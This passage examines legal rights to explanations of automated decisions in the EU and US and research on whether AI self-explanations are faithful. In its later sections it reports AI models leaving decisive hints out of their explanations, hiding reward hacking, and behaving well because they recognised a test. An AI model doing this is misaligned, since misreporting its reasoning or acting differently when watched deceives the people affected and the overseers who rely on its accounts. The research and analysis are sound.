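If the company that rejected the data analyst is in the EU, her best claim today comes from the GDPR. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include explicit consent, but even then the company must let her give her view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

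The score alone decided her case, because the recruiter interviewed the ten highest-scoring applicants and never opened her file. The company might still argue that the recruiter made the decision. In December 2023, however, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another firm draws strongly on it. Her claim would be much weaker if the recruiter had read her application and formed a view of it.

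On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), the Court explained what such a person can ask for. A woman had applied for a phone contract, and an algorithm had rated her as financially unreliable. The credit agency refused to explain the rating, relying partly on its trade secrets. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumers' organisation, reports that the Court recognised a "genuine right to explanation". The agency had to set out, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles" actually used to produce her rating.

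The Court also ruled that a company can't comply by simply handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

The word "actual" brings this standard close to faithfulness. A justification that a model writes afterwards may be fair and well argued, but it doesn't satisfy the ruling if it describes a different process from the one that produced the score. But "procedure and principles" is a much coarser level of description than activations, and following the Court's suggestion about different data requires only changing the input and running the system again.

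A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The ruling is easier to apply to a credit score built from a list of weighted factors than to a language model. The hiring company knows the visible parts of the procedure, which are the prompt, the documents it supplied, the score and the cut-off. It doesn't know the principles, because nobody wrote a rule about employment gaps, but it can find out by experiment that the gap lowered the candidate's score by 17 points. It is unclear whether a court would accept a set of experiments as an account of the principles, although the Court's own suggestion indicates that it might.

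The rules may change. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament in August, according to *AI Act*, a client update from the law firm DAC Beachcroft (Kowalski, 2026).

### Does the AI Act's right to an explanation apply yet?

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR doesn't. According to the official text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, it applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects on a person, or affect them to a similar degree, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

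Annex III includes recruitment. Kowalski adds that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system can be high-risk even if a human is involved. A provider may assess its own system as exempt if it only performs a minor task, such as preparatory work. But *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for businesses that the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center wrote for the Austrian government, points out that an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. A tool that scores applicants from their work histories would very likely be high-risk for this reason.

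According to the manual, the main difference from the GDPR is that Article 86 also covers decisions that aren't fully automated. It would apply to a recruiter who reads the file and lets the score influence their decision, as long as the score is more than a minor factor. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, which BEUC takes to mean that it doesn't apply where the GDPR gives a right to an explanation. If so, it will mainly be used for decisions that people and AI systems make together.

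On paper, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended Act in full, and none of the exceptions to the general date mentions Article 86.

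In practice, Article 86 probably gives the candidate nothing yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed Article 6(2), which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk. Her lawyer could answer that Article 86 doesn't depend on Article 6(2), because it refers directly to the list in Annex III, which is already published. But Article 111(2) creates a second obstacle. If a high-risk system was on the market before Chapter III applied, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date onward.

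Article 86 doesn't cover the screening tool if it isn't yet high-risk, and if it is, Article 111(2) seems to exempt the company using it. The wording is untidy because parts of Chapter III have different starting dates, but the natural date for a hiring tool is 2 December 2027. This is an interpretation of the text, and a court that gave more weight to the purpose of the right could disagree.

Article 111(2) will still matter after the December 2027 deadline. In a recital, the European Parliament and Council explain that if one unit of a system was lawfully on the market before the deadline, the provider can keep supplying more units of the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. Read literally, this would let a company that uses an old, unchanged tool reject applicants for years without owing them an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended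 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For other systems, much will depend on whether replacing the language model inside a tool counts as a significant change to its design.

It is also unclear how much an Article 86 explanation must contain. BEUC argues that the Court's account of "meaningful" information under the GDPR should also apply to Article 86, which uses the same word and serves a similar purpose. BEUC wants the explanation to let people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, so they can complain to the authorities. It also wants companies to explain decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly when they refuse one.

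As BEUC argues, a right to complain is of little use to someone who can't tell whether anything went wrong. But "the main elements of the decision" is an odd way to describe a report on whether the provider validated its system, and a deployer could reasonably read the phrase more narrowly. BEUC seems to recognise this difficulty, since it asks the EU for guidelines and suggests legislation if those don't work.

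### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The United States has had a simpler rule for credit since long before language models existed. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. The lender can't just tell her that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender can give a factor such as "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against her.

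American law thus requires explanations to be faithful but doesn't require much detail. A lender that copies a language model's self-explanation into its letter risks giving an inaccurate reason. If the letter cites high existing debt but the model marked the applicant down for something else, the reason is inaccurate even if her debts are high. The lender would do better to change each factor, run the model again and report the factors that mattered most, though it could still miss a factor it didn't test.

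The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated in guidance in 2022 and 2023 that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check that any guidance is still in effect before relying on it. Withdrawing guidance doesn't change the duty itself, which comes from the statute and Regulation B.

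The rule applies only to credit. The rejected data analyst couldn't use it to find out why she didn't get an interview.

### Showing that a system is fit for use

An authority that supervises hiring tools needs different information than a candidate does, and Article 13 is closer to meeting that need. A provider must design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that include the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm, and the arrangements for human oversight. Where appropriate, the instructions must include how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

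Article 13 requires the instructions to describe technical features that provide information relevant to explaining an output, but only "where applicable". The provider of a screening tool with no such features could argue that it has nothing to describe.

The provider must also keep technical documentation for the authorities, including the system's general logic and main design choices. For a tool built on another company's language model, this would probably mean the choice of model, the prompt, the criteria for the job and how the software turns the model's text into a score. An inspector would have to test the tool to find the 17-point penalty for an employment gap, because the penalty isn't a design choice and wouldn't appear in the documentation.

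Two other provisions help with testing. To check whether a tool treats racial groups alike, a tester has to know or estimate the applicants' race, which is among the kinds of data that EU law protects most strictly. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, with strict safeguards. It also lets public bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law obtain documentation through the authority that supervises AI systems on the market.

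These powers suit the authority's problem much better than individual explanations do, because a small difference between groups might not show up even in 200 honest letters.

The authority will have to wait for most of this material, because Article 13 and the duty to keep technical documentation are in the postponed sections of Chapter III. The European Parliament and Council attribute the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Kowalski expects the final guidelines on which systems are high-risk by the end of 2026.

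Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This doesn't help the candidate either, because she sent her résumé to a company and never interacted with the tool.

### The risks of general-purpose models

The screening tool's provider may know little about the language model inside it. Article 53 therefore requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document how it trained and tested the model, and to give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. The model's provider must also publish a summary of the training content. Providers of some models released under open licences are exempt from the documentation duties.

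Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models, including by having people try to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents.

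A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives these duties more detail. Its transparency chapter includes a form listing what a provider should document. Under its safety and security chapter, providers of models with systemic risk should write down how they will manage the risks and report on each model before release. Following the Code is one way to demonstrate compliance, but the European Parliament and Council note that such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a system conforms to the law.

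These duties began on 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's article *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The Office can now request a provider's documents. Under Article 92, it can also evaluate the model if the documents don't settle whether the provider has complied, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Its experts can ask for access through the model's ordinary interface or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This is the closest the Act comes to examining a model's internals. It lets regulators look for internal explanations but doesn't require the provider to have any.

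That is probably sensible for now, because no provider could fully explain a frontier model's computations. But it makes a regulator's understanding depend on which tests the provider chose to run. A provider could evaluate a model thoroughly by the Code's standards and still miss that the model behaved well only because it recognised the test. The lens experiment on blackmail suggests this can happen.

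The documentation also becomes less detailed as it is passed along. The model's provider informs the firm that builds the screening tool, which informs the hiring company, which informs the candidate. The provider has access to the model's activations but knows nothing about the candidate's application, which the hiring company holds. The hiring company may know nothing about the model beyond what its supplier put in the instructions. The Act does not require them to combine what they know to explain her score.

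### How financial supervisors approach explanation

The problem is more acute for banks and insurers because supervisors already expect them to understand the models they use. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) examines how well those expectations suit modern AI. The paper comes from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, which works with central banks worldwide.

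Authorities define explainability differently. US banking agencies define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asks whether the people affected can understand how a system reached its result, and Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority asks how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. A bank could meet the US definition with a chart of input scores that would be useless to a customer.

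Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how it arrived there. The US standards agency NIST uses the two words the other way round. Regulators who borrow a definition without checking for this difference could ask a bank for the wrong document.

Supervisors wrote most of their rules on managing models before language models became common, and the rules rarely mention explainability. They imply a need for it by requiring boards to understand a model's limits, or independent staff to check that the model is conceptually sound. The rules are also stricter for riskier models, and they count complexity as a risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that explanations therefore matter most for the models that are hardest to explain.

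Models are harder to explain when a firm buys them from another company. In a 2024 British survey, half of the responding firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because of third-party models. Supervisors differ in how they handle this problem. American guidance allows banks to rely more on testing how outputs respond to changed inputs and on comparisons with other models. Japan accepts checks based on the best available information. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says that a model a firm doesn't fully understand is not fit for purpose. Taken literally, that standard would exclude every commercial language model from the uses it covers.

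Explanation methods only partly solve the problem. Explanations from SHAP, LIME and similar tools can misrepresent a model's decision, change drastically when the input changes slightly, or fail to apply to other customers. No generally accepted measure shows whether an explanation is correct or complete. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues have similar doubts about reasoning traces, and suggest that supervisors may need to ask for several methods together.

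They also report advice that the International Association of Insurance Supervisors published in July 2025. It recommends fitting the explanation to the reader, giving auditors and supervisors more technical detail than policyholders. One sample explanation for customers says that driving history had a 40% impact on a premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. This is easy to read, but it doesn't tell the customer how much she would save by moving or buying a different car. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote an example from Singapore's guidance that is more useful to someone deciding what to do next: "your mortgage would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower".

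If a system is too complex to explain well, the insurance supervisors suggest using a simpler one, or keeping the complex one only to challenge and refine a traditional model. If a firm still can't achieve the explanation it needs, they say it should consider guardrails and human oversight instead. They use "guardrails" to cover more than detectors that block requests, and give better data management as an example. They also want a system to fail safely or pass the case to a person when it meets conditions it can't handle with confidence.

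### Should better performance excuse a weaker explanation?

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues go further, proposing that supervisors could allow a complex model that falls short of their standards of explanation, provided that the shortfall is limited and the model performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. Supervisors would also consider how risky the use was. In return, the firm would repeatedly test whether the model gave stable results, monitor its outputs, strengthen human oversight and data controls, and install circuit breakers that halt the model in extreme conditions. For important uses, the firm would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly.

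They are more cautious about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses. One option is an output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce the requirement. Suppose the standard method puts a bank's risk-weighted assets (its loans and other assets, adjusted for risk) at €100 billion, while its AI model puts them at €60 billion. With the 72.5% floor in the current international rules, the bank must use €72.5 billion. At a minimum capital ratio of 8%, it needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of the €4.8 billion its model would imply. A stricter floor of, say, 85% for AI models would raise this to €6.8 billion. The bank would still gain from a better model, but an undetected error could do less damage.

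There is a decent case for accepting a less clear explanation in return for more accurate decisions. If a simple model wrongly refuses 600 of 10,000 creditworthy borrowers and a complex one wrongly refuses 450, insisting on the simple model gives everyone a clearer explanation but denies loans to 150 more people who should have had them. The clearer explanation may help some of them contest the refusal, but probably not all.

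Supervisors might not be able to tell when the conditions were met. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would limit waivers to small gaps in explainability, but they report that there is no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete. They also acknowledge an opposing view, from Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, that complex models don't always predict better than interpretable ones. Singapore's financial authority warns that a bank testing generative AI may not have a right answer readily available to test against. A loan can also take years to go bad, so a bank may have to judge a model's performance long before it knows the results.

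The proposed safeguards also catch some faults much better than others. Stability tests would catch a model that scored the same customer 40 one day and 70 the next, but not one that consistently took 17 points off everyone with an employment gap. Human oversight could help, but the experiments with users suggest that it would miss many errors. A bank would therefore also need to test for particular unfair patterns, such as differences between groups.

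A financial supervisor also can't waive a customer's rights under other laws. Even if it accepted a bank's lending model, the bank would still have to explain automated refusals to European customers and give American customers specific reasons for being refused. The exchange makes most sense where mistakes show up quickly and nobody needs a reason for the decision, as when a bank forecasts how much cash a branch will need. It is poorly suited to refusing mortgages, unless the bank can show that its reasons are accurate enough for the people it refuses.

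### What the rejected candidate could be told

If the GDPR applies to the data analyst's rejection, the company could answer her request with a letter like this one. Any figures not given earlier are invented.

> We rejected your application because our screening tool gave it 41 points out of 100, which placed it 163rd of 200. We interviewed the ten applicants with the highest scores, the lowest of whom had 84. Nobody on our staff read your application before we rejected it. The tool uses a language model made by another company. We gave it your résumé, the job advertisement and instructions to assess your experience, skills and qualifications. We gave it no other information about you. After receiving your request, we scored your application 20 more times with the same version of the tool. The scores ranged from 38 to 45, with an average of 41. We then changed one thing at a time and scored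 each version 20 times. Without the eighteen-month gap between jobs, your average was 58. With a different college's alumni network, it was 44. With three more years of database work, it was 50. None of these changes would have brought you into the top ten. The tool also wrote that your database experience was limited. Our test suggests that more experience would have raised your score, but by less than removing the gap between jobs. We do not know why the tool treats the gap or the college as it does. You may ask a member of our staff to assess your application, send us anything you would like them to consider, and contest the decision. You may also complain to the data protection authority.

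In the letter, the company reports what it did, and it tests the model's own note instead of repeating it. It runs each test more than once because a language model can give different answers to the same input, so a difference in a single comparison could be due to chance. Scoring the original and three changed versions 20 times each takes only 80 runs, and none of them requires access to the model's activations.

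The company's lawyers might object most to the admission that nobody read her application, because it helps to establish that the decision was automated and so raises the question of whether Article 22 allowed it. For the same reason, it may be the most useful sentence in the letter to her. The line about the college is awkward too, since it gives her a reason to suspect discrimination. The letter would be more comfortable to read without that line, but it would explain her score less well.

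The letter does not name any one change that would have secured her an interview. "You would have succeeded if" explanations work best when one fact separates success from failure. She was 43 points short of tenth place, and there may be many combinations of changes that would have closed the gap, most of them useless to her. The company should tell her this plainly and not pick the combination that makes it look best.

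The company could measure the effect of the college, but it could not tell whether that effect reflected race because it had no access to the model's activations. It also couldn't determine what in the training data had led the model to penalise gaps, or rule out influences it hadn't thought to test.

If the provider had replaced the model since the rejection, even the 80 runs would come from a different system than the one that scored her. The company could prevent this by recording the version, prompt and settings for every decision and requiring its supplier to keep old versions available for a time. It could also run the same tests on all 200 applications to see whether people with employment gaps generally lost points. Nothing about language models stops it from learning that, so "we do not know" would not be an adequate answer if the authority asked.

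## Can an explanation be both convincing and true to the model?

A company that tests its screening tool can tell a rejected candidate that the gap in her employment lowered her score by 17 points and that her college's alumni network lowered it by 3. In the tool's own note, she reads that her database experience is limited. Most people would probably find the note more convincing, because employers often turn applicants down for lack of experience, and nobody can say why an alumni network should matter.

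Users tend to prefer explanations that are clear and give familiar reasons. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, readers were more likely to believe that they were seeing how the AI reached its answer when they read an argument written after the fact than when they read the actual reasoning trace. Developers and auditors, however, need to know what really caused an output, and the cause may be something no person would think of. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, imagine a model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. It writes that it relied on white blood cell count and serotonin levels, and the doctor accepts the prediction because these reasons seem medically sensible. But the prediction actually depended on the number of days since the patient's last visit. If they knew this, the doctor would ignore the prediction and the developer would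 repair the model.

The two aims conflict only when people would find the model's actual reasons odd, objectionable or hard to follow. If the candidate's score had been low because of her database experience, the note would have been both convincing and true. She would read the same note either way, so she cannot tell from it whether it is true.

### How training can favour the convincing explanation

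After a language model has learned to predict text, companies usually train it further on human preferences. The model writes two or more answers to a request, people choose the one they prefer, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The company then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose raters compare two notes explaining the candidate's low score, one citing her database experience and the other her employment gap. They can see her résumé, her score and both notes, but not the computation behind the score. If 80 of 100 raters prefer the database note, training makes the model more likely to write notes like it. This would happen whether the gap had lowered her score by 17 points or not at all, because the reward depends only on what the raters can see.

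Agarwal and colleagues argue on similar grounds that preference training favours plausible explanations and could reduce faithfulness. They add that models first learn from trillions of tokens of human writing, and so tend to give the reasons a person would give. Their argument shows that preference training doesn't ensure faithfulness. They did not compare models trained with and without human preferences, so it remains unclear whether this training reduces faithfulness.

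Harm is easier to see when developers train explanations to look like human ones. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses systems with two parts. The first selects words from a review, and the second uses only those words to decide whether the review is positive or negative. The selected words therefore seem guaranteed to be a faithful explanation of the decision.

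In their example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. Suppose the system calls the review negative because of the word "Iran", and would call it positive if the film were about Hawaii. People rarely admit to judging by a country's name, so training a system to pick the words people would pick rewards it for leaving "Iran" out of the explanation. The first part can make its decision based on "Iran" but send "disappointed" to the second part, which then reaches the same verdict. A reader would think the system had made an innocent mistake about one word and would not notice the prejudice.

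Jacovi and Goldberg also found signs that the first part can pass on its own decision in a hidden form. They trained a separate classifier to predict such systems' decisions from only the positions of the highlighted words. On one set of film reviews, the classifier was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't prove that the second part used the positions, but it could have done so without any reader noticing.

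### Testing explanations with planted hints

Researchers usually don't know what caused a model's answer, so they introduce a cause of their own. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they take the hint to be the cause and check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose explanation acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

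If a hint changes 200 answers out of 1,000, and the model acknowledges the hint in 50 of those 200, the acknowledgment rate is 25%. The 800 unchanged answers don't count.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer always came first. Models gave wrong answers because they followed this pattern, and their explanations never mentioned it.

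Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model asked whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. When "plausible" was option B, the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the two options were swapped, it chose B again, so it now judged the sentence implausible, and explained that a midfielder like Silva would not usually take a throw-in. Each explanation looks reasonable alone, but together they suggest that the model's answer depended more on the position of the option than on anything about football.

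Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in 2025, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, the study used six kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates of acknowledgement modestly before they levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

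Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, some released in 2026. He used 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The five kinds of hint that added text changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace had depended on the hint, and found that 69.7% acknowledged it.

The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the variation, and two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Young thinks training methods matter more, although these models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

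The kind of hint also mattered. The table shows Sonnet's verdicts next to those of a second method, which searched each trace for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet (%) | Acknowledged, according to the second method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
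| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Tags in the question gave this as the answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Somebody had taken this answer from a database without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

In Sonnet's figures, models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules most often and social pressure least often. This is somewhat reassuring for people who look for cheating, but worse news for a user who mentions their own opinion and then reads an argument for it that seems independent. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

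Users often see only the final answer. A rough keyword count found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but part of the gap may exist because the answers are short.

We can't use these rates as estimates for models in general. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. He attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgement. He also didn't test any closed commercial models, so we can infer little from his figures about the newest systems from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

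### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

The hint test counts an explanation as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that such an explanation may only be incomplete. Any readable account leaves out most of a model's computation, so it could omit the hint and still correctly describe other factors that led to the answer.

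They first reproduced the bleak result with three small models. At least 80% of the switched answers came with reasoning that did not mention the hint. They then applied two other tests to this supposedly unfaithful reasoning.

One test replaces the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning contributed to it and the explanation passes. In many settings, more than 20% of the explanations passed, and 60% did for one model with one kind of hint. The other test alters the model's weights so that it unlearns a single step of the reasoning, then checks whether the answer changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the explanations that could be tested this way passed.

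Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 explanations per question to see whether the hint would come up eventually. If n of the samples switch to the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For hints attributed to a professor, this reached nearly 90% for one model with 16 attempts, though it stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints in tags or in a visual pattern, extra attempts made little difference. By Zaman and Srivastava's own reasoning, the omissions in those cases look more like real unfaithfulness.

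The 90% figure should not reassure someone who reads only one explanation. If each attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), but 87% of the explanations would leave it out. The 90% result shows the model can produce the missing information, which may help an investigator who can sample many times.

The three-dots test also measures something different from the hint test. Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to make an algebra mistake that produces the professor's answer. The algebra then contributes to the answer, but a reader would not learn why the model made the mistake. Zaman and Srivastava found that reasoning can contribute to an answer even when it never mentions the hint. They claim only that a missing mention doesn't prove unfaithfulness, and their evidence supports that. But for a rejected candidate,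 an explanation that leaves out the decisive reason is about as bad as a false one.

### Why faithfulness is hard to measure

Researchers can only infer faithfulness from the effects of changes, and small decisions about how to do this can alter the result.

Researchers have to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young's second method passed any trace that contained a phrase such as "the professor believes", while Sonnet had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. If a model mentions the professor, says it will work the problem out independently and then gives the professor's answer, its trace could pass the phrase test but fail Sonnet's. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 97.3% and 53.9% in the table. It also affects how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 by the phrase test and seventh according to Sonnet.

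A model may also change its answer by chance. Suppose 100 answers switch to the hinted option, but 20 of them would have switched on a second run without any hint. If 60 explanations mention the hint, all from the other 80 cases, the measured rate is 60%, but the correct rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Young chose settings that reduce randomness but ran each question only once under each condition. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that researchers should not treat a single run as definitive.

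Deleting the words an explanation marks as important can be a misleading way to test it. The model may keep its answer because it can fill in the missing words from general knowledge, or change its answer because the damaged text is unusual. Removing even a comma can change some models' answers, so a developer could mistake sensitivity to punctuation for evidence about the explanation.

Better experiments would reduce these errors but not remove all the disagreement. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that requiring an explanation to be accurate is incomplete, because one first has to decide what the explanation claims. If a tool highlights two words in a review, the highlighting might mean that the verdict would change without them, or that they would be enough to produce the verdict on their own.

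Researchers then have to decide which changed inputs will test the claim, and how to combine the results into one figure. Shanklin and colleagues write a faithfulness measure as

faithfulness = A [ ℓ( s(x), s(x′) ) ]

Here s(x) is the model's score for the original input x, and s(x′) is its score for a changed input x′. The rule ℓ measures how well the two scores fit the explanation's claim, and A combines the results over all the changed inputs, usually by averaging. Eight existing measures have been rewritten in this form. They differ in these choices but share the idea that an explanation should match the model's behaviour.

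Their analysis covers scores and highlights for parts of an input, but not written self-explanations. The same questions still help with the dispute over hints. The hint test assumes an explanation is meant to include every decisive influence, while the three-dots test assumes only that the text contributed to the answer. Sampling 16 explanations and counting a success if any mentions the hint changes how the results are combined.

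### An explanation that passes one test and fails another

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who has high debts and a missed payment, and gives high debts as the only reason. To test this explanation, we could keep the debts and clear the missed payment. If the model still predicts a refusal, the debts were *sufficient*. We could also clear the debts and keep the missed payment. If the predicted chance of refusal falls, the refusal *depended* on the debts.

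The table gives the chance of refusal under two possible models. One penalises applicants who have either problem, and the other penalises only those who have both.

| Application | Model that penalises either problem (%) | Model that penalises only both together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| High debts and a missed payment | 90 | 90 |
| High debts only | 90 | 10 |
| Missed payment only | 90 | 10 |
| Neither | 10 | 10 |

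Under the first model, the explanation passes the sufficiency test because high debts alone keep the chance of refusal at 90%, but it fails the dependence test because clearing the debts changes nothing. Under the second model, both results are reversed.

Neither test is wrong. An applicant needs the dependence test to learn whether paying off her debts would help, while a supervisor needs the sufficiency test to learn whether the lender refuses people for debt alone. The explanation "We refused you because of your debts" is too vague to answer either question.

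Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between three common measures, using a model with four inputs and three explanations of it. Each explanation ranks first on one measure. One of them gives exactly the right effect for changing each input alone, but it ranks last on the other two measures because they are based on what happens when two inputs change together.

### Choosing a test for credit refusals

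The same problem arises with the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. Under the official commentary, the reasons given must be accurate and lenders may not leave out a principal reason, so a notice can break the rule even if everything in it is true. But the commentary doesn't prescribe one method for finding the principal reasons.

Shanklin and colleagues examine a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. It compares a refused applicant with a reference applicant whom the lender would approve, and divides the difference in their scores among the factors. The method switches the factors from the reference applicant's values to the refused applicant's in every possible order and averages each factor's effect. The notice then names the factors with the largest shares.

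The reasons given for a refusal depend on which applicant is used as the reference. A five-year credit history may look like a serious weakness when compared with an excellent record, even if most people who barely qualify also have five years. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval line, because the notice should explain why the applicant was refused and help her see where she fell short. One of the commentary's examples uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's method allows such a reference, though its researchers illustrated it with a much stronger applicant.

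How to treat factors that act together is harder to settle. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only if she has both. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in her file. Whichever factor of the pair is added last gets the full 4, and each is last in half of the possible orders, so each averages 2. A notice with room for two reasons therefore lists late payments and inquiries.

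Yet correcting either factor in the pair would remove all 4 points. Suppose the lender approves anyone with a total below 6. Her total is 9.5. Removing only the late payments would lower it to 6.5, and removing only the inquiries would lower it to 7, so neither would get her the loan. Correcting only her credit use would lower it to 5.5, and she would be approved. If the credit bureau had recorded her credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

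Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would not fix this. If a model penalises applicants for having either of two problems, this method would give both problems a value of zero for an applicant who has both. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the law support a reference near the approval line but don't settle how to divide joint effects. They want lenders to state which test they used and why it fits.

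That is sensible, but it lets a lender try eight measures and report the one on which its explanations score best. A regulator could reduce this risk by making lenders choose the measure before they see the results. For the applicant above, an extra sentence might help more than a better formula: "Your short credit history and high credit use counted against you only in combination."

### Should an explanation try to convince?

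Jacovi and Goldberg object on ethical grounds to making plausibility a goal. A person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, but a system built to be plausible is designed to persuade them that the decision was right. The difference matters most when the model is wrong. They compare an honest explanation of a mistake to an innocent error, and a persuasive explanation that hides the mistake to a lie.

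Jacovi and Goldberg want explanations that people can understand. They argue that faithfulness to the model is not enough, because people read intentions into what a system shows them. If a tool highlights three sentences, a reader may assume that the model summarised the text and based its decision on the summary. They therefore propose that the model first make its decision using the full text. A second component then looks for a passage that would by itself lead the model to the same decision, and presents that passage as supporting evidence.

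This makes it easier for an explanation to be both convincing and true, because the explanation is a weaker claim. But such an explanation might not expose the prejudice in the film review. A model might reach its verdict because of "Iran" even though "disappointed" also supports that verdict. Highlighting "disappointed" would then be accurate as supporting evidence but useless to someone looking for bias.

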